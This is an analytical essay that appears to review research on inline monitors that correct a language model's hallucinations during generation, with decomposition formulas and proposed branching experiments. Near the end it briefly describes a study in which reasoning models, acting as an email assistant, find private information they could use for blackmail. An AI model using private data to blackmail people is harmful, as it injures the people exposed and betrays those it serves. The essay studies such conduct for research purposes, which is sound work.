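In its simplest form, copying cannot explain the fall in RLFR's error count. The count includes errors that are later corrected, so a policy that wrote a false date and then corrected it would not lower the count. Copying could lower it only if the policy learned to check a claim before writing it.

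Some evidence suggests that a few words can prompt a model to do more checking. In an experiment described in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" after two models had finished reasoning about difficult mathematics problems. The models reasoned further and gave better answers, although the sentence contained no new facts. The effect was weaker when the context also included a long stretch of other material, which suggests that edits might have less effect late in a long answer. Because the added sentence directly asks for a check, the experiment does not show that a model would go on to start further checks unprompted.

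Copying can also make an answer worse. In one RLFR answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, an early edit correctly fixed a detail. A later edit wrongly retracted the case itself, with a statement that the policy was not familiar with it. After that, the policy repeatedly discussed the case and immediately retracted what it had written. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of inline answers, usually after a mistaken edit near the start that contradicted the premise of the user's question.

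They regard these failures as evidence that edits can change the model's beliefs. Copying fits the failures at least as well, since the policy repeated almost the same retraction each time. The model may also have been continuing from a false premise, because later sentences can build on the statement "I'm not familiar with this case." The failures don't resemble a general improvement in care, since a careful writer would have noticed that the case was real.

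### Breaking a run of errors

A language model learns to predict likely continuations, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by controlling the share of errors in a model's history.

The researchers gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Small models could do a single step almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

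Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy also fell when it contained errors. Greater size therefore largely solved the problem of long context, but not that of earlier mistakes.

In this result, a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Errors in the history therefore did not automatically make the next answer wrong. They made the model worse at a step it could otherwise do, rather than only giving it a false premise to build on.

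Deleting mistakes also helped. Gemma-3-12B stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers on every turn worked less well. Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled their context and their accuracy later collapsed.

Models that reason before answering may be less affected by their earlier errors. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on were equally accurate on turn 100 however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than produce a plausible continuation, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. If this holds for factual writing, breaking up a run of errors would do little to improve what such models write next, though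 an edit could still help in other ways.

However, reasoning does not protect a model from every kind of error in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before solving it from scratch. On a set of hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one failed solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems but fell from 88% to 82% on the 2025 set. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, the models' attempts resembled the failed solution more closely when they had seen it. These results may conflict with Sinha's because each turn in the running-total task required a new addition, whereas Cheng's models were looking at a wrong answer to the same problem they had to solve.

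*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models became more confident after seeing answers in their context, even incorrect ones, and became more susceptible as the mistakes accumulated.

If the policy continues runs of errors, replacing a false claim should help more than leaving it in place with a correction beside it, as RLFR does. In a similar experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the models that the failed solution was wrong and warned against copying it, but accuracy on most tests remained well below the level without any failed solution. The exception was MMLU, which depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A correction beside the error may therefore be enough for facts, where the right answer can replace the wrong one, but not for a long argument whose structure the model reuses.

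Cheng and colleagues compared a labelled error with no error. But without a monitor's correction, the same error would usually remain in the text unlabelled, so the correction can be worth adding even if it does not restore full accuracy. For example, the algebra monitor of Elimelech and colleagues left the faulty line in the text and still raised the final score.

### When corrections make later answers worse

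In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that corrections hurt performance, although they had expected an improvement. They used 17 collections of short texts, each with a classification task such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. An ordinary prompt contained eight example texts with their correct labels. The corrective prompt also included the label the model had first predicted for each example. It ended with a new text and the model's first prediction for it, and the model had to supply the final label.

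The researchers varied how many of the eight first predictions were wrong and needed correcting. The corrective prompt worked as well as the ordinary one when none were wrong, but significantly worse when a quarter were, and its performance fell further as the share rose to 100%. The four main models had 6 to 8 billion parameters, and preliminary tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results.

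Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the swapped labels confused the models about the task. A more specific possibility is that the models copied the pattern of corrections. If all eight examples show a wrong first prediction, a model may change the ninth prediction too, even if it was right. This would also explain why performance fell as the share of corrections rose.

An inline monitor is less likely to teach the policy that lesson. RLFR's trained policy received about six edits in an answer of about 60 claims, so most of its claims were left unedited. After an edit, the policy also moved on to a new claim and did not have to revise an old one. The claims in an answer usually share a subject, so a corrected fact can be relevant to later claims, while the texts in the classification prompt were separate examples chosen at random. If a monitor flagged nearly every claim, the policy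 would no longer have mostly unedited claims in its context, and it might start to treat whatever it had just written as wrong.

The content of the correction may matter too. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025) reports that models solved mathematics problems better when their prompts showed wrong answers alongside correct ones. Adding wrong answers helped more than adding more correct examples, even without explanations of the mistakes. A model can compare two worked solutions to find where one goes wrong, which it can't do with only the labels "positive" and "negative".

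Corrections might be useful to the monitor even when they do not help the policy. In *ReFL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of corrective examples, half of them with a wrong first prediction, in front of a statement, then trained a probe to decide whether the statement was true. With Llama-3-8B, the probe was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the best other method they tried. Those methods differed in other ways too, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference. But if corrections in the context do alter the activations this much, an inline monitor's edits could also change how its own probe scores later claims.

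## Dividing the gain between the edits and the later behaviour

RLFR's best configuration reduced hallucinations by 58%, which Prasad and colleagues divide into three parts. They attribute 10 points to the policy effect, because the trained policy hallucinated less even with no edits in its context. They attribute another 35 points to the in-context effect, which is the change in later text caused by earlier edits. The last 12.5 points are the direct effect, which is the errors that edits fix or retract minus the damage they do to true claims.

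The in-context effect is the largest of the three and the main reason to insert edits during generation instead of showing them to the user afterwards. But its size depends on the order in which the formulas assign credit, and it may include changes unrelated to how the policy responds to a correction.

### The formulas, and the numbers that go into them

The calculation compares three runs: the original Gemma-3-12B in a silent run, the trained policy in a silent run, and the trained policy in an inline run. Let $G_{\text{base}}$, $G_{\text{silent}}$ and $G_{\text{inline}}$ be the average number of hallucinations per answer in each. These counts include hallucinations that an edit later repairs. Five more quantities describe what the monitor and the edits do in the inline run:

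- $C$ is the number of real hallucinations per answer that the monitor catches.
- $F$ is the share of those that an edit fixes.
- $R$ is the share that an edit correctly retracts.
- $A$ is the number of false alarms per answer.
- $S$ is the share of false alarms after which the policy maintains the claim, so that the true claim survives.

Together they give the net number of repairs per answer:

$$D = C(F+R) - A(1-S)$$

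In this notation, the paper's four formulas are

$$\text{policy} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{silent}}}{G_{\text{base}}}$$

$$\text{in-context} = \left(1 - \frac{G_{\text{inline}}}{G_{\text{silent}}}\right)(1 - \text{policy})$$

$$\text{direct} = \frac{D}{G_{\text{silent}}}\,(1 - \text{policy})$$

$$\text{overall} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{inline}} - D}{G_{\text{base}}}$$

The factor $(1 - \text{policy})$ equals $G_{\text{silent}}/G_{\text{base}}$. It converts a share of the trained policy's hallucinations into a share of the original model's, so that all the parts use the same unit. After substitution, $G_{\text{silent}}$ cancels from both denominators, and the sum of the three parts is

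$$\frac{(G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{silent}}) + (G_{\text{silent}} - G_{\text{inline}}) + D}{G_{\text{base}}} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{inline}} + D}{G_{\text{base}}} = \text{overall}$$

The parts would add up to the total gain whatever the numbers were, so the fact that they do is no evidence that the formulas match each part to its real cause.

The next table is calculated from the paper's published results, averaged over three runs of each kind with one edit sampled per flag. All rows except the last are counts per answer, and rounding sometimes changes the final digit.

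| | Original model, silent | Original model, inline | Trained policy, silent | Trained policy, inline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations written | 17.53 | 12.99 | 15.78 | 9.69 |
| Hallucinations caught | 10.90 | 8.04 | 9.57 | 5.42 |
| Fixed or correctly retracted | 1.86 | 1.69 | 5.00 | 3.03 |
| True claims damaged | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| Net repairs | 1.11 | 0.95 | 3.74 | 2.08 |
| Hallucinations left over | 16.42 | 12.04 | 12.03 | 7.61 |
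| Overall reduction | 6.3% | 31.3% | 31.4% | 56.6% |

For the trained policy, the policy effect is $1 - 15.78/17.53$, or 10.0%. The in-context effect is $(15.78 - 9.69)/17.53$, or 34.7%, and the direct effect is $2.08/17.53$, or 11.8%. These add up to 56.6%. Sampling 32 edits at each flag and keeping the best raises the in-context effect to 35.4% and the direct effect to 12.5%, which brings the total to the headline figure of 58%. So sampling a single edit per flag provides most of the benefit.

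For the original model with inline edits, the same table gives an in-context effect of 25.9% and a direct effect of 5.4%. On Goodfire's web page about the project, Prasad and colleagues give the in-context effect as 24.9%. The difference is too small to matter, but 25.9% is the better figure to quote because the table supports it.

Chance variation does not seem to be a serious problem. Across the three runs, the trained policy's in-context effect ranged only from 34.3% to 35.1%, and its direct effect from 10.8% to 13.3%.

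The formula for the direct effect gives a retraction as much credit as a correction. In the trained policy's inline runs, edits fixed 0.96 hallucinations per answer and correctly retracted 2.07, while false alarms damaged 0.95 true claims. The fixes and the damage nearly cancel, so almost all of the net benefit comes from retractions. For anyone who wants a monitor to supply right answers as well as withdraw wrong ones, it is useful to look at $F$ separately.

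### The same results with the credit assigned in another order

The published formulas credit insertion first, so every hallucination that disappears between the silent run and the inline run counts towards the in-context effect, and the edits are credited only with repairing those that remain. However, the edits could have repaired some of the missing hallucinations if they had appeared.

The silent run shows the effect of the edits when insertion has not already reduced the errors. In that run, the trained policy's edits made 3.74 net repairs per answer, a direct effect of 21.3%. The direct effect was only 11.8% in the inline run because the policy wrote fewer errors for the edits to repair. The edits themselves were no worse, repairing 56% of the caught errors in the inline run and 52% in the silent run.

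Suppose a builder already has the trained policy and shows its edits to the user as notes after each answer. By the paper's counting method, this removes 31.4% of the original model's hallucinations. Inserting the edits during generation removes 56.6%, so the builder gains about 25 points from insertion rather than the 35 in the published breakdown.

| Source of the reduction | Insertion credited first | Repairs credited first | Average |
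|---|---|---|---|
| Policy effect | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Inserting the edits | 34.7 | 25.2 | 30.0 |
| Repairs made by the edits | 11.8 | 21.3 | 16.6 |
| Total | 56.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

The last column is a Shapley split, a method from game theory that economists use when several causes combine. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain how to calculate it. One adds the causes in every possible order, records how much each contributes when it is added, and averages the results. For cause $j$ out of $n$ causes, the share is

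$$\phi_j = \sum_{s} \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(s \cup \{j\}) - v(s)\big]$$

$s$ is any possible set of the other causes, $k$ is the number of causes in that set, and $v$ is the reduction when a given set is switched on. Two causes have only two possible orders, so insertion's share is the average of 34.7 and 25.2. Audoly and colleagues note that this is the only method with four properties: the shares add up to the total, they do not depend on the order, a cause that never changes the result gets a share of zero, and the shares are linear in the outcome.

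Those properties are good for a bookkeeping rule, but the result does not measure what caused what. When causes interact, there is no single correct way to divide the total between them. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* illustrates this with an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together, but neither works without the other. The drug's direct effect is therefore zero, and so is its indirect effect through the protein, yet the treatment cures people. RLFR has the opposite kind of interaction, because insertion and repair can each deal with some of the same errors.

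Another option is to report the interaction separately, as in the "4-way decomposition" that VanderWeele proposed for medical research. The *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains the method. Applied loosely to RLFR, it gives 34.7 points for insertion alone, 21.3 for repairs alone and −9.5 for the overlap. The overlap is negative because the combined benefit is smaller than the sum of the two separate benefits.

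The published 35-point figure measures how many fewer hallucinations the policy wrote in the inline run. The 25-point figure measures what a team gains by inserting edits it already has into the text. The 25-point figure is usually better for deciding what to build, because a product must have the edits before it can insert them, and it could show them without inserting them.

### How much of the gain belongs to training

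The 10-point policy effect understates what training achieved because it covers only the policy's unaided writing. Training rewarded the policy for writing good edits, and its edits improved much more than its unaided writing did. In silent runs, net repairs rose from 1.11 per answer before training to 3.74 afterwards. The formulas include that improvement in the direct effect, which makes it look like the monitor's achievement.

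The overall reductions in the earlier table are easier to divide. Training raised the reduction from 6.3% to 31.4% in silent runs and from 31.3% to 56.6% in inline runs, a gain of about 25 points each time. Insertion also added about 25 points, both to the original model and to the trained policy. If repairs always count, the total divides into about 6 points for the original model's edits, 25 for insertion and 25 for training, and the order in which the last two are added hardly matters. This pattern may be a coincidence, since the results come from one model of 12 billion parameters and one set of prompts.

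Applying the Shapley formula to all three causes attributes 19 points to training, 27 to insertion and 11 to repairs. The same results can therefore give training a share of 10 to 25 points, depending on the method. A statement such as "training contributed 10 points" means little without a description of what the other parts include.

The table is fairly encouraging for a team that cannot train its policy. Inserting the untrained model's edits into the text removed as many hallucinations as training the policy and leaving its edits out. Prasad and colleagues conclude from this result that some of the in-context effect comes from inserting edits at all, whatever their quality. The answers would be unpleasant to read, though, because many of the untrained model's corrections were wrong.

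The quality of the edits may still account for part of the effect. With edits inserted, the original model wrote 26% fewer hallucinations and the trained policy wrote 39% fewer. The trained policy's edits may have been more useful as context, or training may have made the policy respond more strongly to any edit. A builder could test this by inserting the trained policy's edits into the original model's answers. If the original model's hallucinations then fell by about 39%, the better edits would be responsible for the difference.

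### What else the in-context effect may contain

The in-context effect is the whole difference in hallucinations between the trained policy's silent and inline runs, so it also includes the effect of anything else that differs between those runs.

Redrawing the rest of the draft after each edit should not distort the comparison. The system discards that text however its claims score and keeps the claim it flagged, so redrawing does not favour true claims over false ones. A system that discarded flagged claims and tried again would get a second chance to avoid mistakes, so its builder would need a control run with the same number of redraws and no edits.

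In an inline run, the inserted text counts towards RLFR's maximum answer length. Most of the published edits are between about 30 and 100 tokens long, so six of them could take up a few hundred tokens that the policy would otherwise have written. The policy could then produce fewer hallucinations because it wrote less, and the formula would count that reduction as part of the in-context effect.

A rough calculation shows how much the length limit could matter. The trained policy's answers contained about 59 claims in inline runs and 63 in silent runs, where about a quarter of the claims were hallucinations. If the length limit caused the whole difference, the four lost claims would have included one hallucination, accounting for about 6 of the 35 points. If the inline count also includes one claim from each of about six edits, the policy's own claims fell by ten, and the lost text would account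 for about 14 points. The true figure could also be close to zero, because many answers may have ended before they reached the limit.

Losing the end of an answer may remove more errors than these averages suggest. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at different lengths. At 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were supported, and at about 500 words, 90.5% were. They concluded that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use less reliable ones. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. RLFR's prompts call for as many specific details as possible, so its policy probably also runs short of reliable facts.

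To measure the effect of the limit, a builder can repeat the inline run with a limit that applies only to the policy's own text. It takes less work to shorten each silent answer until it contains as much of the policy's text as the matching inline answer, then recount the hallucinations.

Zhao and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the in-context effect would be as large in stronger models. Prasad and colleagues attribute the effect partly to edits that stop errors from compounding. Zhao's team tested for compounding by putting a mistake in the first sentence of a biography, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and having GPT-4o continue. Later sentences were 91.2% accurate after the false opening and 90.8% accurate after the original one. Errors were weakly correlated, at about 0.1, but only between neighbouring facts.

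This is a limited test of compounding, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. GPT-4o also made far fewer errors than Gemma, so there were fewer for an edit to prevent. Still, the result suggests that with a stronger model, any in-context effect would have to come mostly from something other than removing false premises.

**Claims inside the edits.** Gemini extracts claims from the finished answer, which in an inline run includes the edits. If an edit replaces one wrong date with another, Gemini may count the new date as a fresh hallucination and add it to $G_{\text{inline}}$. This would make the in-context effect look too small. The trained policy's inline answers averaged about 2.4 failed edits and 0.95 damaging false alarms. If each of these added one false claim to the count, the estimated in-context effect would be about 19 points too low, which would more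 than offset the effect of any text lost to the length limit. A damaging false alarm could also count against the system twice, once as a hallucination in the text and once in the formula for the direct effect.

Counting could also err in the other direction. Gemini reads the whole answer when it judges a claim, so if the next sentence withdraws the claim, Gemini may no longer count it as one the answer makes. The hallucination would then be missing from $G_{\text{inline}}$, and the formulas would attribute the edit's repair to the in-context effect.

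Removing the edits from each inline answer before grading would fix both problems, and the system can do this because it can identify exactly which text it inserted. The grader then scores only the policy's own words, and grading the edits separately gives their direct effect. The difference between the count from the stripped answers and the published kind of count would show how much the inserted text matters.

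Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, which could also affect the result. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that language models used as judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model, and that this bias is harder to detect than other known biases of such judges. RLFR is at some risk of this because Gemini's labels shaped the training rewards, although its graders check facts with a web search rather than simply choosing the answer they prefer.

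Leakage is unlikely to explain most of the in-context effect, because the original model had no training on Gemini's judgements and inserting edits into its answers still produced an effect of 25.9%. Leakage could more easily explain the policy effect and the improvement in the edits, since both come from training. Even without leakage, visible corrections could influence a grader, for example by making the rest of the answer look carefully checked. Grading the answers without their edits would test this. Having people or a model from another developer grade the same answers would test for a bias specific to Gemini.

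About 3% of inline answers broke down after a mistaken edit. These answers may contain few hallucinations, which would count as an improvement, but even if they contained none, they would account for less than 3 of the 35 points. A builder can report the results with and without them.

These checks would give a more precise estimate of the in-context effect, but finding out how the effect arises requires experiments in which the researcher randomly chooses which edits to insert and where.

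### What a report needs to publish

RLFR's results table gives error counts, repair rates and false alarms for each run, so readers can work out the alternative splits themselves. Goodfire also offers a public viewer with selected answers from before and after training, where readers can click on a flagged claim to see the edit. These answers are useful for checking individual judgements, but they cannot confirm an average. The results table omits the length of the answers and does not separate claims written by the policy from claims inside edits.

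To let others check how it divides the gain, a report on an inline monitor should include:

- **Silent and inline runs of the same policy.** If the project also trained the policy, the report needs both runs for the original model too, four in all.
- **Hallucinations per answer in every run**, counted before any credit for repairs.
- **What happened after each flag:** errors fixed, errors correctly retracted, failed edits, true claims maintained and true claims damaged.
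- **The overall reduction in the silent run**, so that readers can calculate the gain from insertion with the repairs credited first.
- **The formulas, with the order in which they assign credit.**
- **The number of prompts that each run lost to technical failures**, with all comparisons made on the prompts that every run completed. During RLFR's data collection, failures removed about 9% of the answers, and long answers may be more likely to fail.
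- **The length of the policy's own text and of the inserted text**, along with the share of answers that reached the limit.
- **Separate counts of claims and hallucinations in the policy's text and in the edits.**
- **A second set of grades** for a sample of answers, from people or from a model that had no part in labelling the training data, with the edits removed.
- **Results for each random seed**, and not only the average.
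- **A random sample of complete answers**, with every flag, edit and grade marked.

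## Testing the in-context effect with controlled insertions

Comparing RLFR's inline and silent runs can show that the policy hallucinates less when the system inserts its edits, but not which feature of the edits is responsible. Unlike a silent answer, an inline answer contains corrected facts, about six interruptions, perhaps a few hundred extra tokens, and several examples of a writer checking a claim. The two answers also diverge after the first edit, so by the third flag the monitor may be evaluating claims in one answer that never appear in the other.

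Comparing passages within a single run is worse, because the monitor flags claims where the policy seems unreliable. The text after a flag would probably contain more errors than the text elsewhere even if the edits had no effect. Isolating the effect of the edits requires keeping the text identical up to a flag and changing only what comes next.

### Branching from a saved prefix

The basic test has four steps:

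1. Run the policy with its monitor until a flag, then save the question and the answer up to the end of the flagged claim. This is the prefix.
2. Copy the prefix several times and add something different to each copy. Each copy is a branch.
3. Sample many continuations from every branch, with the same settings and the same allowance of new tokens.
4. Grade only the claims in the continuations, without telling the grader which branch they came from.

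Let $Y$ be the share of false claims in a continuation. The effect of an edit $e$ after question $q$ and prefix $a$ is

$$\tau(a) = E[Y \mid q, a, e] - E[Y \mid q, a, \varnothing]$$

where $\varnothing$ means that nothing is added. The policy's weights and all the earlier text are the same on both sides, so any difference beyond chance comes from the edit.

Chance matters a great deal, because each continuation is a random draw. With $P$ prefixes and $n$ continuations per branch, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

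$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{Pn}}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is how much the true effect varies between prefixes and $\sigma_w$ is how much continuations of the same branch vary. Suppose these are 10 and 20 percentage points. With 100 prefixes and 8 continuations per branch, the standard error is 1.4 points. Sampling 80 continuations instead of 8 reduces it to 1.05. Doubling the number of prefixes reduces it to 1.0 and needs only a fifth as many continuations, so it is usually better to collect more prefixes.

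The branch with no insertion also needs new continuations. If a researcher picks prefixes from answers that ended badly and compares the edited continuations with the original endings, some will be better by chance.

Five branches cover the main possibilities. The examples use the invented lighthouse, which the town built in 1923 and the model dated to 1887.

| Branch | What the policy reads next | What the branch helps to rule out |
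|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The prefix alone | Recovery that would have happened anyway |
| Neutral filler, as long as the edit | "The history continues below, in order of date." | An effect of any interruption or of extra length |
| Correct edit | "Correction: the town built it in 1923." | (This is the edit under test.) |
| Silent replacement | "1923" in place of "1887", with no remark | An effect of the right fact alone, without a visible correction |
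| Edit on a true claim | After the true sentence about the harbour mouth: "Correction: it stands two miles inland." | A benefit from any edit, right or wrong |

If the correct edit does no better than the filler, its content is irrelevant. If silent replacement works as well as the correct edit, the right date was enough and making the correction visible added nothing. If the correct edit works better than silent replacement, the visible correction must help enough to outweigh the harm of leaving the error in place.

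The last branch needs different prefixes, which end in true claims, and its own baseline with nothing inserted. True claims that the monitor wrongly flagged are better for this than randomly chosen ones, because a monitor's mistakes probably cluster around obscure names and dates. If a mistaken edit still improves later claims, that would be evidence that edits help by signalling careful writing rather than by removing false premises.

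### Separating the claims that depend on the corrected one

In the lighthouse answer, the claims about the lamp and the centenary depend on the corrected date, while those about the lantern room's colour and the designer's name do not. Grading the two groups separately is the clearest test of the false-premise explanation, because if that explanation is right, only the first group should improve.

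A language model can do the sorting. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to label each sentence of a model's reasoning with the earlier sentences whose information or logic it used. A builder could adapt the prompt to ask whether each later claim relies on the flagged one. The labeller should see the original prefix, not the edit. Otherwise, it may find more connections in the branches where a correction draws attention to the date.

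An edit can also change how many dependent claims the policy writes. After a retraction, the policy may avoid the subject and write only a few safe dependent claims. A report should therefore give the number of true and false claims in each group, as well as the percentage that are false.

### Adding doubt at the first wrong step

The largest branching experiment on this question, reported in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026), inserted numbers expressing confidence rather than corrections. It tested four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) on school and competition mathematics. After every step, the models wrote one tag giving their confidence in that step and another giving their confidence that everything so far was correct.

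The models' own tags were almost useless for finding errors. At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the tags distinguished right steps from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.56, where guessing would give 0.50.

To find out what the models would do with better information, Theron started from 15,200 attempted solutions and kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in 2,017 of these attempts. On a separate set of 100 faulty solutions that people had labelled, it found the exact step 85 times. Theron then cut a sample of the attempts just after the wrong step, set both tags to 10%, 50% or 95%, and had the model continue. Two other branches kept the model's own tags, and one of them also inserted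 the sentence "Wait, I think Step *k* contains an error", where *k* was the number of the wrong step.

For comparison, Theron also inserted 10% and 95% tags after steps in solutions without errors. The experiment produced 27,568 continuations in all. The table shows the percentage that reached the right answer under the ordinary instructions.

| | Wrong step: own tags | Wrong step: 95% | Wrong step: 50% | Wrong step: 10% | Wrong step: "Wait" | Correct step: 95% | Correct step: 10% |
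|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 21.2 | 25.9 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 20.8 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

At a wrong step, every model gave more right answers after a 10% tag than after a 95% tag, by 3.7 to 22.5 points. The tags differ only in the number, so the gap must come from how the model interprets the number, not from the interruption or its length. Comparing two tags is a stricter control than comparing an edit with neutral filler, because filler differs from an edit in wording as well as message.

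The 10% tag gained 10.2 points over the 95% tag in Llama and 3.7 in Mistral, but 7.4 and 1.8 points over the model's own tags. The smaller figures are more useful to a builder deciding whether to add a warning, because the alternative is usually to add nothing rather than a statement of confidence.

The first column also shows why the baseline needs fresh continuations. Qwen recovered from 21% of its wrong steps by continuing again from the same point with no new information. Most of the original attempts had ended in a wrong answer, so comparing against them would have counted this recovery as a benefit of the tag.

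Theron repeated the test with an added instruction to re-examine earlier steps if the second tag fell below 50%. With a 10% tag after a wrong step, Phi-4 now reached the right answer 38.5% of the time, Qwen 38.0%, Llama 32.5% and Mistral 9.4%. For all but Mistral, the instruction made a bare number nearly as useful as the "Wait" sentence, which identifies the wrong step. Those three models' accuracy with the two insertions differed by at most about 4 points under the same instruction.

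The same combination did the most harm on correct steps. Llama finished 76.2% of its correct prefixes successfully after a 95% tag but only 53.4% after a 10% tag, a loss of 22.8 points. Qwen lost 5.8 points and Mistral lost 11.0. Phi-4 lost 9.1, but this was within the range of chance because it had only 18 correct prefixes.

**What the models did after a tag.** Theron measured backtracking, where a model reconsiders its earlier work, by searching the continuations for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". In a manual check, 94% of the matches were genuine backtracking. Under the ordinary instructions, changing the tag at a wrong step from 95% to 10% raised the share of continuations with backtracking from 4% to 13% in Qwen, from 17% to 34% in Llama, from 5% to 11% in Mistral and from 21% to 45% in Phi-4.

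With the extra instruction and a 10% tag, Llama backtracked in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% from correct ones. Phi-4 backtracked in 83.5% of continuations in both cases. The models responded to the tag and hardly at all to whether the step was wrong, so they did not act as a second check on the monitor.

Counting how often a model backtracks is also a poor substitute for grading its answers. Under the ordinary instructions, Phi-4 backtracked about half as often after the "Wait" sentence as after a 10% tag, but it reached the right answer far more often after the sentence. This may be partly because the sentence already introduces the reconsideration, so the model can go straight to correcting the error. The sentence also gives more information than the tag, because it names the step and states that there is an error.

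Theron did not try the "Wait" sentence on correct steps. It was the most effective insertion at wrong steps under the ordinary instructions, but the harm it does after a false alarm is unknown and could well be greater than that of a 10% tag. Theron can calculate a break-even precision for each model from the tag results alone. This is the precision above which a monitor's warnings do more good than harm.

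Theron lists several limits. The models were small, and none had been trained with reinforcement learning for long reasoning, as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were. The tags always went at the first error the judge could find, whereas a real monitor will sometimes be late. Both tags always changed together, so their separate effects are unclear. Phi-4 solved so many problems that only 25 wrong prefixes remained, and its 24.5% correction rate after a 10% tag has a 95% confidence interval from 12.5% to 38.0%.

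The experiment is also hard to apply to factual writing, because every step in a mathematics solution leads towards one final answer. It measures whether a model repairs an error and everything that follows from it. It provides no evidence on whether doubt about one fact makes later statements about unrelated facts more accurate, which is the most interesting part of the effect in RLFR.

### Inserting a correction before, at or after the error

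Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, varied the timing of the insertions. Their questions were about the technical standards that define internet protocols, which provide a limited set of facts to check against. They took 40 pieces of reasoning that led to a hallucinated answer and used OpenAI's o3 to find the first incorrect statement in each, keeping only cases where o3 gave the same result five times.

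o3 then wrote a correction in the style of the model's reasoning, with phrases such as "Hmm...", and inserted it before, at or after the first error. The researchers discarded the rest of the text and had DeepSeek-R1-14B continue. As a reverse test, they planted a false statement early in 30 pieces of sound reasoning. Two experts read each of the 150 results and judged, among other things, whether the model adopted the inserted statement and whether the final answer was still wrong.

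Corrections inserted earlier changed the subsequent reasoning more than those inserted later. The model adopted about 72% of the inserted statements, but only 22.5% of the hallucinated cases ended with the error reversed. In some failures, the model rejected the correction and then introduced a new false statement, while in others it accepted the correction but made a different error elsewhere. Corrections worked better when the errors came from false facts planted in the question than when the model had apparently failed to learn the right fact from its training data.

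The comparison doesn't by itself show that a monitor should intervene as early as possible, because moving an insertion earlier changes three things at once. An earlier insertion reaches the model before it has built on the error. It also removes the error, because the researchers discard everything after the insertion point. Finally, it leaves more of the answer for the model to rewrite, so the outcome is more likely to change by chance.

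Continuing the reasoning from each of the three points without an insertion would separate the effect of timing from the effect of rewriting. Lu and colleagues did not do this. Their 150 results consist of three edited versions of each hallucinated case and one of each sound case, with the unedited reasoning as the control. Judging by Theron's baseline figures, the missing comparison could matter, because a model sometimes recovers by chance when it generates a continuation again.

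An inline monitor can correct an error only after the policy makes it, so it can edit either immediately or some sentences later. To test the effect of this delay, a builder can let the policy write zero, one or three sentences after the flagged claim, insert the same edit, and grade an equal amount of new text in each branch. Each delay needs its own baseline, and the grading should exclude sentences written before the edit, because the edit could not have changed them.

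### When handwritten edits give the wrong answer

Researchers often write the insertions for such tests by hand to control the content. Macar and colleagues argue that handwritten insertions can make the effect look too small. They distinguish on-policy text, which the model could plausibly have written at that point, from off-policy text, which it would not have.

The blackmail study compared off-policy and on-policy insertions in fictional scenarios where a model acting as a company's email assistant finds private information that it could use for blackmail or report to others. It tested four reasoning models, one with 32 billion parameters and three with more than 200 billion, which makes it a rare source of evidence on large models. The researchers inserted short sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a pause into the models' reasoning. The off-policy sentences were handwritten,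 taken from a different model, or taken from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy insertions, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning.

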